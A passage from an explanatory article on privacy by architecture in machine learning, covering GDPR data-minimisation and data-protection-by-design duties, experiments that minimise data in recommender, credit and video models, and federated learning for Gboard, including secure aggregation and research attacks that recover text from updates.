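# Privacy by Architecture in Machine Learning and the GDPR's Data-Minimisation Duty

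## What privacy by architecture means and which legal duties it is measured against

*Privacy by architecture* protects personal data by limiting what a system is technically able to do with it, while *privacy by policy* relies on a promise about how the data will be handled. For example, a company that sells a voice assistant could collect customers' recordings on its servers and promise, in a privacy notice, to delete them, which is privacy by policy. Under privacy by architecture, it would instead build the assistant so that the customer's phone turns speech into commands and no recording ever reaches the company.

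The difference matters most when circumstances change. A company that holds recordings may get a new owner, a court order or a sudden need for training data, and any of these can lead it to break its promise. If the company never had the recordings, none of these events can give it access to them. But customers cannot tell from the outside which of the two assistants they have, so they must also take "we never receive your recordings" on trust until somebody has inspected the software and monitored what leaves the device.

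The choice matters especially in machine learning because developers improve models by training them on data, often about people, and European law restricts what they may do with such data. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A data-protection authority in each member state enforces it, and the authorities issue common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Whether a technical design can count as compliance depends on which of the regulation's duties is at issue and on what the company can prove.

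### Where the distinction comes from

*Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009), a guide for software engineers, introduced the terms "privacy by policy" and "privacy by architecture". Privacy by policy relies on "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what it does with their data and they accept or decline. Privacy by architecture covers designs that collect as little identifiable data as possible, rely on anonymisation, and store and process data on the user's own device. *Design for Privacy* (Kafura, 2009), a set of lecture slides from Virginia Tech, names two factors that a designer can vary. The first is how much information a central server receives. A location service can work out on the phone what is nearby, or it can send the phone's position to a server, which can then pass it on. The second is how much of a person's identity a transaction reveals, since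 a system can often check a role or a right without asking for a name. Both factors are matters of degree, and most real systems combine architecture with policy.

The broader idea of "privacy by design" dates from the 1990s, when it was developed by Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. She summarised it in seven principles: prevent harm instead of repairing it, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, keep full functionality, secure data throughout their life, stay open to inspection, and put the user first. Cavoukian writes in *Privacy By Design* that the world's privacy commissioners unanimously endorsed the concept in October 2010. Their resolution also invited authorities to work the seven principles into legislation, according to her office's primer, also called *Privacy by Design*.

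Privacy by design is broader than privacy by architecture, though readers of the later legal texts easily confuse the two. Cavoukian meant her principles to cover business operations and governance as well as technology, as she explains in her implementation guide, also titled *Privacy by Design*. A staff training programme, for example, can be part of privacy by design but not of privacy by architecture, because it doesn't change what the system can do.

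Engineers complained that the principles gave them little to build from. In 2011 Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that data minimisation was the necessary first step in engineering such systems. Diaz gave two examples in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a talk that the Oxford Internet Institute recorded in November of that year. In an electronic petition system, the provider sees the votes but not who cast them. In a road-toll system, the provider has to know who the driver is to send a bill, so the design hides the driver's locations instead, for example by having a unit in the car compute the fee and report only the total. Diaz concluded that each system needs its own kind of minimisation, and she warned against checklists that a company can complete while the risks remain.

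In the 2014 column *Can You Engineer Privacy?*, Gürses drew a distinction that explains many of the later disputes between engineers and lawyers. Researchers who treat privacy as confidentiality want to reduce the trust that people must place in an organisation. For them, data minimisation means that, by default, a user stays anonymous and nobody can link one visit to the next. A typical tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a user prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. These researchers also avoid designs that depend entirely on a single party, and they publish their code and protocols for scrutiny. Researchers who treat privacy as control accept that organisations will hold data, and try to make those organisations trustworthy through transparency. They take data minimisation to mean collecting only the data needed for the stated purpose.

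The GDPR uses the term in the latter, milder sense. For example, a shop that needs names and addresses to deliver parcels can comply with the legal duty and still fail the engineers' test completely.

At first, this work had little effect on ordinary practice. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014), a review by the EU's network-security agency, ENISA, found that privacy-enhancing technologies were still not a standard part of building systems. The EU legislature then made data protection by design a legal duty.

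### The duties in the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies only to *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identified directly or indirectly, for example through a name, an identification number, a location or an online identifier. Deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means that the company or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, including singling the person out from a group. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

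Data that fail this test are anonymous, and the regulation does not apply to them. *Pseudonymised* data, which a company can tie to a person only with additional information that it keeps separately, remain personal data. (Whether one and the same record can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another is a question that has occupied the courts.)

*Processing* is equally broad, covering collection, storage, alteration, use and even erasure. A system that receives a recording, removes everything identifying and deletes the original has therefore processed personal data, and the regulation applies to that processing even if it lasts only seconds.

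The duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the party that determines why and how personal data is processed. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. A party can be a controller without seeing the data, so a company that writes phone software and decides what it does with people's speech does not avoid the role merely because the speech stays on the phones. The regulation exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, but a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the text) adds that it still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for such processing.

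The regulation relies largely on privacy by policy to govern the relationship between controller and processor. The two sign a contract under which the processor acts only on documented instructions, deletes or returns the data when the service ends, and submits to audits. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of appropriate technical and organisational measures, and a processor can cite its architecture as well as its contractual commitments to show that it meets this requirement.

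A controller also needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds that make processing lawful. Five are consent and necessity for a contract with the person, for a legal obligation, for somebody's vital interests or for a public task. The sixth is *legitimate interests*, which allows processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Health data and biometric data used to identify someone need a further justification, such as explicit consent. No design supplies a legal basis by itself. Even if an assistant handles speech on the device, its maker still needs a legal basis for any personal data the maker processes.

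Three principles in Article 5(1) matter most for system design:

- **Purpose limitation**, in point (b): a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes.
- **Data minimisation**, in point (c): the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes.
- **Storage limitation**, in point (e): the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

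All three refer to a purpose that the controller chooses. If the purpose of the voice assistant is to set a kitchen timer, the company does not need the recording once the timer is running. If the purpose is also to train the next speech model, the recording may still be necessary, and the questions are whether the company may pursue that purpose and whether it could train the model with less data. Architecture can show how little data a given purpose needs, but not whether the purpose is a good one.

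Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance (*accountability*). An authority therefore does not have to accept without evidence that an architecture complies.

Article 25(1), on data protection by design, obliges the controller to implement appropriate technical and organisational measures that put the data-protection principles into effect, both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing itself. It names pseudonymisation as an example of a measure and data minimisation as an example of a principle. The duty is softened by the factors the controller takes into account, which are the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Article 25(2), on data protection by default,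 requires that the system process only the data necessary for each purpose without the user having to do anything. This covers the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and the number of people with access.

Article 25 binds controllers only. A firm that merely sells a privacy-preserving product to others has no duty under it, though its customers do.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU and now amends its own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, separately. In the United States, California limits the collection, use and retention of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, and Maryland has a comparable rule. The EU text may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the law firm Osborne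 Clarke has marked them up against the 2016 text.

### What the EDPB expects of a design

Article 25 is short and abstract, and the fullest official reading of it is the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The Guidelines' central requirement is effectiveness, meaning that a measure must produce the intended result in the particular processing for which the controller uses it. Article 25 therefore prescribes no technique. Controllers have no general duty to keep data on devices or to encrypt a computation, and they can't comply merely by installing a privacy tool. Privacy-enhancing technologies can serve as measures where they are mature and suit the risk, but the EDPB adds that they "do not necessarily cover the obligations of Article 25".

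The controller must also be able to show that the measure works. It should document what it has done, and it may choose indicators such as error rates, a fall in complaints or an expert's assessment. Alternatively, it may explain why it judges the measure to be effective. The Guidelines do not rank either kind of evidence above the other, although a measured rate of successful attacks on a system is much stronger evidence than a memorandum explaining why attacks are unlikely.

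The Board reads the qualifiers in Article 25 more strictly than their wording might suggest. It bases its reading of "state of the art" on a German constitutional ruling of 1978, which places the standard between existing scientific research and the generally accepted rules of technology. A method that exists only in research papers is not yet the standard. Once an effective version is on the market, controllers have to take account of it, and a measure that used to be adequate can cease to be so. Cost includes staff time, and a controller may pick the cheaper of two effective measures, but it may not cite cost as a reason for having no effective measure. If a controller cannot bring an old system into compliance, it may not use that system to process personal data.

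The Guidelines expressly count architecture among the "means for processing", so the duty already applies when a company is deciding whether to send speech to a server. At that point, the EDPB expects the controller to ask whether it needs personal data at all, then whether less data, less detailed data or aggregated data would be enough.

In one of its worked examples, a public transport company wants statistics on journeys to improve its timetables. Passengers pass a ticket through a reader whenever they get on or off, so the records link all the trips made with one ticket. In sparsely populated areas, that link can reveal who the passenger is. The company doesn't need to link trips to plan a timetable, so once a trip is over it stores the route without the ticket identifier. If a single route could still identify someone, the company removes the beginning and end of the route.

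The Board rightly presents this as data minimisation. But the readers do take in the identifier, so the protection depends on the company discarding it afterwards, which a passenger cannot check. The transport company's system is therefore halfway between architecture and policy when judged against the voice assistant that never receives a recording.

Another example on the same scale is an organisation that has to erase the data of members who leave. At first it tells employees to delete the records by hand, following a written procedure. Later it installs software that deletes them at fixed intervals, which the EDPB considers more reliable, provided that the organisation keeps testing it. Deletion then no longer depends on employees remembering to do it, but a manager can still switch the software off.

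The Guidelines accept such mixtures. For purpose limitation, they recommend technical barriers to reuse, such as hashing and encryption, alongside policies and contracts, and they warn that poor organisation can undermine good technology. They also accept basic staff training as a possible Article 25 measure. So "by design" in Article 25 does not mean "by architecture". The law allows and sometimes encourages architectural measures, but an effective promise can also satisfy it if properly supervised and documented.

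### Three claims that a designer can make

When a company says that its design "complies with the GDPR", it may mean any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

The boldest claim a company can make is that the data are no longer personal, so the GDPR does not apply. If this is right, the company needs no legal basis for processing those data and does not have to give people access to them or erase them on request. In *Can You Engineer Privacy?* Gürses calls database anonymisation "a way to exit the legal compliance regime". The claim is hard to prove because the company has to rule out every means of identification that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB also expects it to test for re-identification and to reassess the risk regularly.

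Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, criticises engineers for redefining "privacy" and "anonymity" in ways that do not match the legal meaning. An engineer may call a record anonymous because the server cannot link it to an account, but the record may still fail the legal test if somebody could single out the person by other means. Even when the resulting data are legally anonymous, the anonymising step is itself processing of personal data.

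A company can instead accept that the regulation applies and argue that its design satisfies a particular duty. This narrower claim is usually easier to defend. Suppose the voice assistant sends the company a written transcript of each command but no audio. The transcript is still personal data if the company can link it to a customer. But the company can argue that it has met the duty of data minimisation for audio, because it provides the service without collecting any. An authority would then ask whether the service needs the transcript, and for how long.

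Meeting one duty does not mean meeting the others. The design does not establish that the company has a legal basis for the transcripts or has told customers about them. It may even make it harder to give people access to their data, since the company may not be able to tell whose data it holds. Article 11 partly addresses this problem by not requiring controllers to keep identifying data solely to comply with the regulation.

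The most modest claim is that the design lowers the risk to people and should count in the company's favour wherever the law requires competing considerations to be weighed. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it can argue that customers lose little when it stores transcripts under random codes that change every few minutes. If it wants to reuse data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists encryption and pseudonymisation among the safeguards relevant to whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. If thieves take data that encryption has made unintelligible to them, the company may not have to notify each customer under Article 34. In the first two cases, the company can still lose despite the design if its interest is trivial or the new purpose is too remote from the original one.

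## Recommendation and credit models that work with less data

The GDPR limits a controller to the personal data necessary for its purpose, but it does not say how to measure necessity. Machine-learning researchers have proposed testing this by giving a model less data and measuring how much worse it performs. Data counts as unnecessary if removing it lowers performance by no more than a set amount. A company that runs this test can support its claim of data minimisation with figures.

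### How few film ratings are enough

A film site can recommend the same popular titles to everybody without knowing anything about them. It collects ratings to improve on this, so collecting fewer usually makes its recommendations somewhat worse. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) gave formal definitions of minimisation for such services. They argue that "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR, and they tie the purpose to a measure of performance instead.

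Suppose each user provides only k ratings. Q(all) is the quality of a user's recommendations when the system has all of that user's ratings, Q(k) is the quality when it has k of them, and λ is the largest loss in quality the company will tolerate.

- **Global data minimisation** means finding the smallest k for which the *average* of Q(all) − Q(k) across users is at most λ.
- **Per-user data minimisation** means finding the smallest k for which Q(all) − Q(k) is at most λ for *every* user.

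If nine users in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 0.2, the average loss is 0.02. With λ set at 0.025, the company passes the global test but fails the per-user one.

Biega and colleagues tried this on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, using about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. The recommender had all the ratings from 70% of them. For each of the others, the researchers set some ratings aside as a test, gave the recommender between 1 and 100 of the rest, and compared its predictions with the test ratings. Ratings run from half a star to five stars, and the prediction error is given in stars as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

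One of the two algorithms, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each user by a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. Its error was 0.818 with all the available ratings and 0.843 with seven chosen at random, so withholding 90% of the data raised the error by only 0.025. The other algorithm predicts a rating from those of the 30 most similar users. Its error rose more, from 0.915 to 1.013 with seven random ratings, or to 0.966 if the seven were for the most widely watched films. How much data is "necessary" therefore depends on which algorithm the company uses.

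The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because the system still held everything about the other 70% of users. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 stars also made up 61% of the total, so even a crude guess is seldom far off. Matrix factorisation ranked a user's top ten films as well with a single rating as with all of them. Either the remaining ratings were unnecessary for that purpose, or the measure was too coarse to show what they added.

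The average also hid large losses for some individuals. Losses varied most among people with few ratings, but it was hard to predict who would suffer. With the similar-users algorithm and three ratings per person, six characteristics, including the number of ratings and the variety of genres, explained at most a tenth of the variation. In a plot by Biega and colleagues, users with the most accurate predictions beforehand tended to lose more, which conflicts with their suggestion that people whom a system already serves badly will be harmed most. They also worry, more plausibly, that members of minorities would have to provide more data than others to get equally good service.

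Both definitions give everybody the same k. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, instead looked for the smallest history that preserves a chosen share of each user's recommendation quality. One of their methods starts from the full history and repeatedly removes the least important item until any further removal would push quality below that share. This evens out the quality people receive, but some have to provide much more data than others.

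EASE, a strong recommendation model, needed 49% of the viewing histories in a Netflix dataset to reach 98% of its original quality, and over 98% of them to reach 100%. ItemKNN, a simpler model, needed only 27% of the histories to reach 98% of its original quality, although its recommendations were worse to begin with. Leysen and colleagues conclude that arguably arbitrary technical choices determine which data count as necessary. Article 5 does not specify whether a company should aim for 98% or 100%, or whether it should accept a weaker model that needs less data.

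### Replacing an exact age with a band

A lender can't easily serve an applicant it knows nothing about, but it may not need exact answers. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) describes *generalisation*, a way to coarsen the data a company collects when it uses a model, without retraining the model.

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans using the applicant's age, income and requested amount. The bank runs the model on a set of applications, then trains a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the model's decisions. If the tree's only questions about age are whether the applicant is under 25 and whether they are under 60, their exact age between those limits doesn't affect the result. The bank can then replace the age field on its form with three bands: under 25, 25 to 59, and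 60 or over.

An applicant aged 37 ticks the middle band, 25 to 59. The original model needs a number, so the bank enters a typical value for similar applicants, say 41, and the model approves the loan as it would have at 37. If applicants' ages range from 18 to 90, the band covers (59 − 25) / (90 − 18) = 0.47 of the possible range. On this scale, 0 means that the bank learns the exact age and 1 means that it learns nothing.

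The bank next checks the bands on applications it did not use to build the tree. If 990 of 1,000 applicants get the same decision as before, the relative accuracy is 99%. A bank that tolerates a 2% change can prune the tree and merge more bands, while one that tolerates no change may have to ask for some exact values again. The ten applicants whose decisions changed may include a 26-year-old whom the model would have approved at her true age but refuses when it treats her as 41. As with the film ratings, the average can look good even when all the harm falls on a few people.

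The method preserves the model's decisions, including the wrong ones. In one experiment by Goldsteen and colleagues, a neural network predicted how happy survey respondents were in their marriages with 67% accuracy. The researchers could drop the question about marital status (presumably because only married people answer the question about marital happiness) and merge some answers about general happiness without changing any of the network's predictions.

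They also measured how easily an intruder could pick individuals out of the resulting records. Their risk score is 1 if every record is unique, and it falls as more people share the same combination of answers. The score was 0.788 for the original data and 0.771 after coarsening that left every prediction unchanged. When they allowed 2% of the predictions to change, it dropped to 0.047. The degree of coarsening was a poor guide to the protection people received, since the average width of the bands hardly differed between the two coarsened versions (0.175 and 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1).

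Of the four datasets tested, the weakest results came from real credit data, which covered 421,095 loans from the American platform Lending Club. The features listed in the later journal version, *Data minimization for GDPR compliance in machine learning models* (2021), do not include age, and several, such as late fees received and the amount of the last payment, exist only after the lender has paid out the loan. The age example above shows how the method works, but the experiment does not establish that a bank could shorten its application form in this way.

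Whether coarsening counts as privacy by architecture depends on where it happens. If the form offers only bands, the bank never receives an exact age, and the applicant can see that. Alternatively, software can convert exact answers into bands, which can be wider because their limits can vary with the applicant's other answers. If that software runs on the bank's server, the applicant has to trust the bank to discard the exact answers. Goldsteen and colleagues also propose a form that adjusts each question's bands to the answers already given. Applicants could then choose to answer the most sensitive question last, when a wide band may be enough.

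### Why fewer data need not mean less leakage

Asking for less precise details on a loan form does not protect the past customers whose exact details trained the model. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, provides a framework for distinguishing such cases by where in a system minimisation happens and whom it is meant to stop.

The running example is a hospital that collects patient data and hires a cloud company to train and run a model that predicts disease. An adversary could obtain the training data as patients submit it, or after the hospital has processed it for the cloud company. New patients' data is exposed at the same two points when they submit it for a prediction. An adversary could also get into the hospital's stored records, or obtain the trained model and try to extract information about the people in its training data.

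Patients have to trust fewer parties when their data is minimised earlier. If their own devices strip out details before sending anything, the hospital never receives those details. Deleting columns at the hospital before passing the data on protects patients against the cloud company but not against the hospital. Staab and colleagues apply this distinction to Goldsteen's method, which protects people who submit data for a prediction but needs exact records to find the bands in the first place.

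What the company removes also matters. Dropping whole records protects the people in those records but not the people who remain. It can even increase the risk to those who remain, because a developer who trains for just as long on a smaller dataset shows the model each example more often, which increases memorisation (the storage of training examples in recoverable form). Conversely, differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the trained model, generally requires more data to reach the same accuracy.

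In the film experiment, discarding most of the data made identification only slightly harder. When Biega and colleagues kept only seven random ratings per person, an intruder needed to know roughly two of them, on average, to single out that person's profile. With up to 100 ratings per person, the intruder needed to know about one and a half.

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship between data quantity and risk more systematically. They treated training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, and decided cell by cell what to keep. They tried to keep as few cells as possible while ensuring that a model trained on them had an error at most α higher than a model trained on the full table. Evaluating each choice of cells requires training another model, so finding an exact solution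 is impractical, and they compared approximate methods instead.

On records of 11,162 bank customers from a marketing campaign, the best method kept 18.75% of the data with a 2% drop in accuracy. To measure re-identification risk, Ganesh and colleagues simulated an intruder who has the original data and tries to match each person to a row in the reduced table. On a second dataset, of handwritten digits, the intruder's success stayed close to the maximum for most methods even when only a fifth of the data remained. Images of digits are a poor substitute for personal records, and few real intruders would have the complete originals. In the bank data, risk followed the amount of data more closely, but some reductions in data still brought no corresponding fall in risk.

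A modified version of the procedure gave priority to removing features with many distinct values, which are the most likely to identify a person. On the digits, this more than halved the risk of re-identification for the same loss of accuracy. A company that wants minimisation to protect people should therefore measure the leakage directly and use the result to choose what to remove.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, did this for surveillance video. They trained one model to detect unusual events and another to recognise private attributes such as gender, skin tone and whether a face is visible. They then altered the videos in various ways and retrained both models for each alteration, so that the attribute model could adapt. The table gives some of the results, with detection measured on street-level footage (CUHK Avenue). A detection score of 50 is no better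 than guessing, and lower attribute recognition scores mean less leakage.

| Treatment of the video | Detection of unusual events (AUC, %) | Recognition of private attributes (cMAP, %) | Recognition of private attributes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 70.2 | 0.396 |
| Every fifth frame only | 77.1 | 69.0 | 0.329 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 | 0.211 |
| People masked out | 68.4 | 59.1 | 0.198 |
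| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 | 0.259 |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9 | 61.4 | 0.201 |

Using a fifth of the frames lowered detection by six points and reduced leakage only a little on the first measure, though more on the second. Blurring people lowered detection slightly more but reduced leakage much further on both measures. Removing the background did worse than blurring on detection and on both leakage measures, so a controller would have no reason to choose it over blurring.

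Blurring and masking are harder to choose between, since one is better for detection and the other for privacy. Economists call such options *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Aslam and colleagues recommend blurring combined with every fifth frame as the "sweet spot", but their ranking depends on how much weight they give to each goal. It also relies on leakage measured in a separate set of 515 videos, because the surveillance footage had no labels for private attributes. The recommended setting lowers detection by nine points, and deciding whether a system that misses more incidents is still adequate for its purpose requires legal and practical judgement beyond what the graph shows.

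### Knowing what is necessary before collecting it

All these experiments began with the full data. Biega and colleagues could report a loss of 0.025 because they had the other 90% of the ratings to compare against, and they acknowledge that a working service without those ratings could not measure its loss directly. This is a problem because the legal duty applies from the moment of collection, and a company would have to collect more data than it needs to find out how much it needs.

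The problem is less circular than it first appears, because the company does not need everybody's full data. In the film experiment, a starting group supplied complete histories and the limit applied only to later users. A bank could likewise work out its age bands from one set of applications and use them for all future ones. But the starting group does not benefit from the minimisation, and the company still needs a legal basis for processing its data. Biega and colleagues mention that a company might buy such data from a market without a minimisation duty, which would only shift the burden to people elsewhere.

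*From Principle to Practice* (2024) goes further, with a workflow designed so that clients never hand over full-resolution data, either during or after training. Someone must still choose suitable bands, and a sample of exact records helps with that. Collecting those records from a small group of informed volunteers would be much easier to justify than collecting them from the entire customer base.

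A harder problem is that more data nearly always makes a model slightly more accurate. In many areas of machine learning, error falls along a predictable curve as the training set grows. Suppose that each doubling cuts the error by 7%. A model with a 10% error after training on a million people's records would reach 9.3% with two million and about 8.6% with four million. Each gain is smaller than the last and requires twice as many additional people, but it never reaches zero. If a company's stated purpose is the most accurate model possible, it can always describe the next million records as necessary.

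*Learning To Limit Data Collection Via Scaling Laws*, by Shabanian, Shanmugam and colleagues, describes a system that uses the same curve to decide when to stop collecting data, without first gathering everything. It estimates from the data collected so far how much the model would improve with more, and stops when the expected gain is too small. Someone must still set that threshold, and it makes sense to do so in advance, because a company that sets it after seeing the results can choose one that lets it keep its data.

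Some critics have concluded that the principle is obsolete. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops asked in 2014 who in his right mind could look at the world and claim that data minimisation exists. Biega and Finck (2021) argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that it remains workable. They point to the diminishing returns from extra data in search, translation and image recognition, and to standard techniques that discard noisy or irrelevant data and sometimes improve the model. They also cite Google's 2020 decision to delete new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months as a hint that a large company can manage with recent data.

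This evidence counters the claim that minimisation would cripple machine learning, but it does not establish how much data a company should collect. Biega and Finck accept that the practical obstacles are serious. Legal terms are hard to turn into measurements, and practitioners have little concrete guidance. Minimisation can conflict with fairness, since a company that collects no sensitive attributes will struggle to check whether its model treats groups differently. Removing someone's data from a trained model takes considerable resources, and authorities do too little to enforce the rules. Measurement had improved little by 2025, when Staab and colleagues found no standard metrics or datasets for comparing methods.

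The UK's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also considers machine learning compatible with data minimisation. In its guidance on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, the ICO explains that the principle permits processing personal data, but no more than the purpose requires. It warns that data scientists may by default collect as much data as possible without considering whether less would do. It tells organisations to map every machine-learning process that might use personal data, consider minimisation techniques from the design phase, and ask about those techniques when buying a system.

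The ICO's guidance sets no tolerance for lost accuracy and treats what is adequate and necessary as specific to each case. A bank that had tested its age bands would have useful evidence for the regulator, but no guarantee that the regulator would accept its 2% tolerance. The ICO adds that minimisation techniques do not remove other risks. Some models, including nearest-neighbour models, contain part of their training data in raw form. A film site that bought such a recommender could ask its own customers for just seven ratings each and still hold the viewing histories of thousands of other people whose data was used to train the model.

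## Phone keyboards that learn without sending typed text to the company

A phone keyboard predicts the next word better if its maker trains it on what people type. But people type medical news, bank details and family quarrels, so a company that collected even a tenth of this text would hold a lot of private material. Google trained the prediction model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on users' phones so that the text could stay there.

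Google researchers introduced this method, *federated learning*, in 2016. Many devices train a shared model, and each sends a server its updates to the model instead of its data. Apple has used federated learning for Siri and the iPhone keyboard, and hospitals and banks have used it to train models without pooling their records. Gboard is an unusually well-documented case, although nearly all the figures about it come from Google.

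### One round of training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty Gboard models, each for one language and region. They are small neural networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A server coordinates the training in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones that are charging and on an unmetered network.
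2. Each phone runs the model on text its user has typed, compares the predictions with the words the user chose, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.
3. The phone sends back its *update*, which is the difference between the adjusted parameters and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

Each phone makes several adjustments before it reports, because contacting thousands of phones after every small step could stretch the training over months. In the original algorithm, *federated averaging*, phones with more text count for more. If phone k has n_k training examples and the update Δ_k, and all the phones together have n examples, the new model is

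w_new = w_old + Σ_k (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one parameter is 0.50. Training changes it to 0.60 on the first phone, 0.40 on the second and 0.55 on the third, so the updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. Their average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the new value is 0.51. The server does the same for every parameter. Training Gboard's models took between 430 and 3,600 rounds, with about 6,500 phones in each round. The version that Xu and colleagues describe gives every phone equal weight.

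### What an update reveals

The phone computes each update, a long list of numbers, from what its user typed, so the update can leak information about that text. The model keeps a row of 96 numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes a word's input row only if the word occurs in the user's text. If the input row for "chemotherapy" has changed, for example, the server can tell that the user typed that word.

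*Gradient inversion* can recover much more. A gradient lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, and phones compute their updates from gradients. The attacker starts with random stand-in text, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps altering the text until that gradient matches the one the phone sent. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) expresses this as a search for the text B that minimises

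D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

where B* is the real text, ∇L is the gradient of the model's error, and D measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker needs a copy of the model, which the server always has.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested attacks on Gboard's next-word model. They recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and then the word order, which gave them the sentences. Neither processing the text in small batches nor adding noise on the phone prevented this.

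Text is harder to recover from a gradient that combines a lot of it. DAGER, a strong attack from 2024, can recover up to 128 sentences, but it fails once the number of tokens (words and word fragments) approaches the width of the model's internal representation. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) presents an attack designed to work beyond that limit, in which a participant rather than the server reconstructs other people's text from the combined updates. *SOMP* (2026), another attack on combined gradients, improves most on earlier methods when texts are long and batches are large. Neither result establishes that anyone's messages could be recovered from an average over 6,500 phones, but a company can no longer assume that mixing updates is enough to protect them.

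### Adding up updates that the server cannot read

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of many updates without revealing any individual update. Suppose that, for one parameter, Ana's phone has an update of 4, Ben's has 7 and Chloé's has 2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −26 becomes 74.

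| Phone | Update | Mask shared by Ana and Ben | Mask shared by Ana and Chloé | Mask shared by Ben and Chloé | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | +15 | +8 | | 27 |
| Ben | 7 | −15 | | +20 | 12 |
| Chloé | 2 | | −8 | −20 | 74 |

The server adds 27, 12 and 74 to get 113, which wraps around to 13, the same as 4 + 7 + 2. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can't learn anything about Ben's update from his 12 alone, because with the right masks it could stand for any update from 0 to 99.

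If Chloé's phone loses its connection before reporting, two masks no longer cancel and the total is useless. In practical protocols, the phones exchange backup pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks. The phones must stay online for several exchanges of messages. Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for only two models, US English and European Spanish, and found it notably slower. For the other models, users had to trust Google to combine the individual updates promptly and not keep them.

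The masks also don't stop a server that breaks the rules, because it still decides who takes part and which model each phone receives. If Ben and Chloé are fake phones run by the server, it knows their updates and can work out Ana's as 13 − 7 − 2 = 4. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes an attack that uses fake devices in this way. It succeeds even when each phone adds its own noise, because an honest phone adds only a small share of the noise needed and relies on the others for the rest.

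A dishonest server can also learn about individual people without using fake phones. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server sends different models to different people. If everyone except Ana gets a model rigged to produce an update of zero, the sum is Ana's update, however many people take part. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), the server changes the model's structure so that separate parts of an update each carry information about only a few examples, and averaging does not blend those examples together.

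These attacks show what a server could do, but they are not evidence that Google's servers have done it. Still, privacy by architecture is supposed to protect users even when the company has a reason to break its promises, and secure aggregation offers much less protection against such a company than its name suggests. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, already listed strong protection against an adversarial server as a significant open problem.

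### Limiting what one phone can change

Even if the server is honest, the finished model can leak. Suppose only one user has ever typed a particular door code. The model may memorise it and then suggest it to strangers. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by restricting how much one person's data can affect the result. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

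P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be all the models that complete "the door code is" correctly. With the user's text included, the probability of getting such a model is at most e^ε times what it would be without that text, plus δ. In the Gboard figures, δ is one in ten billion, so ε matters most. At ε = 0 the person's data has no influence, and the permitted influence grows quickly as ε rises.

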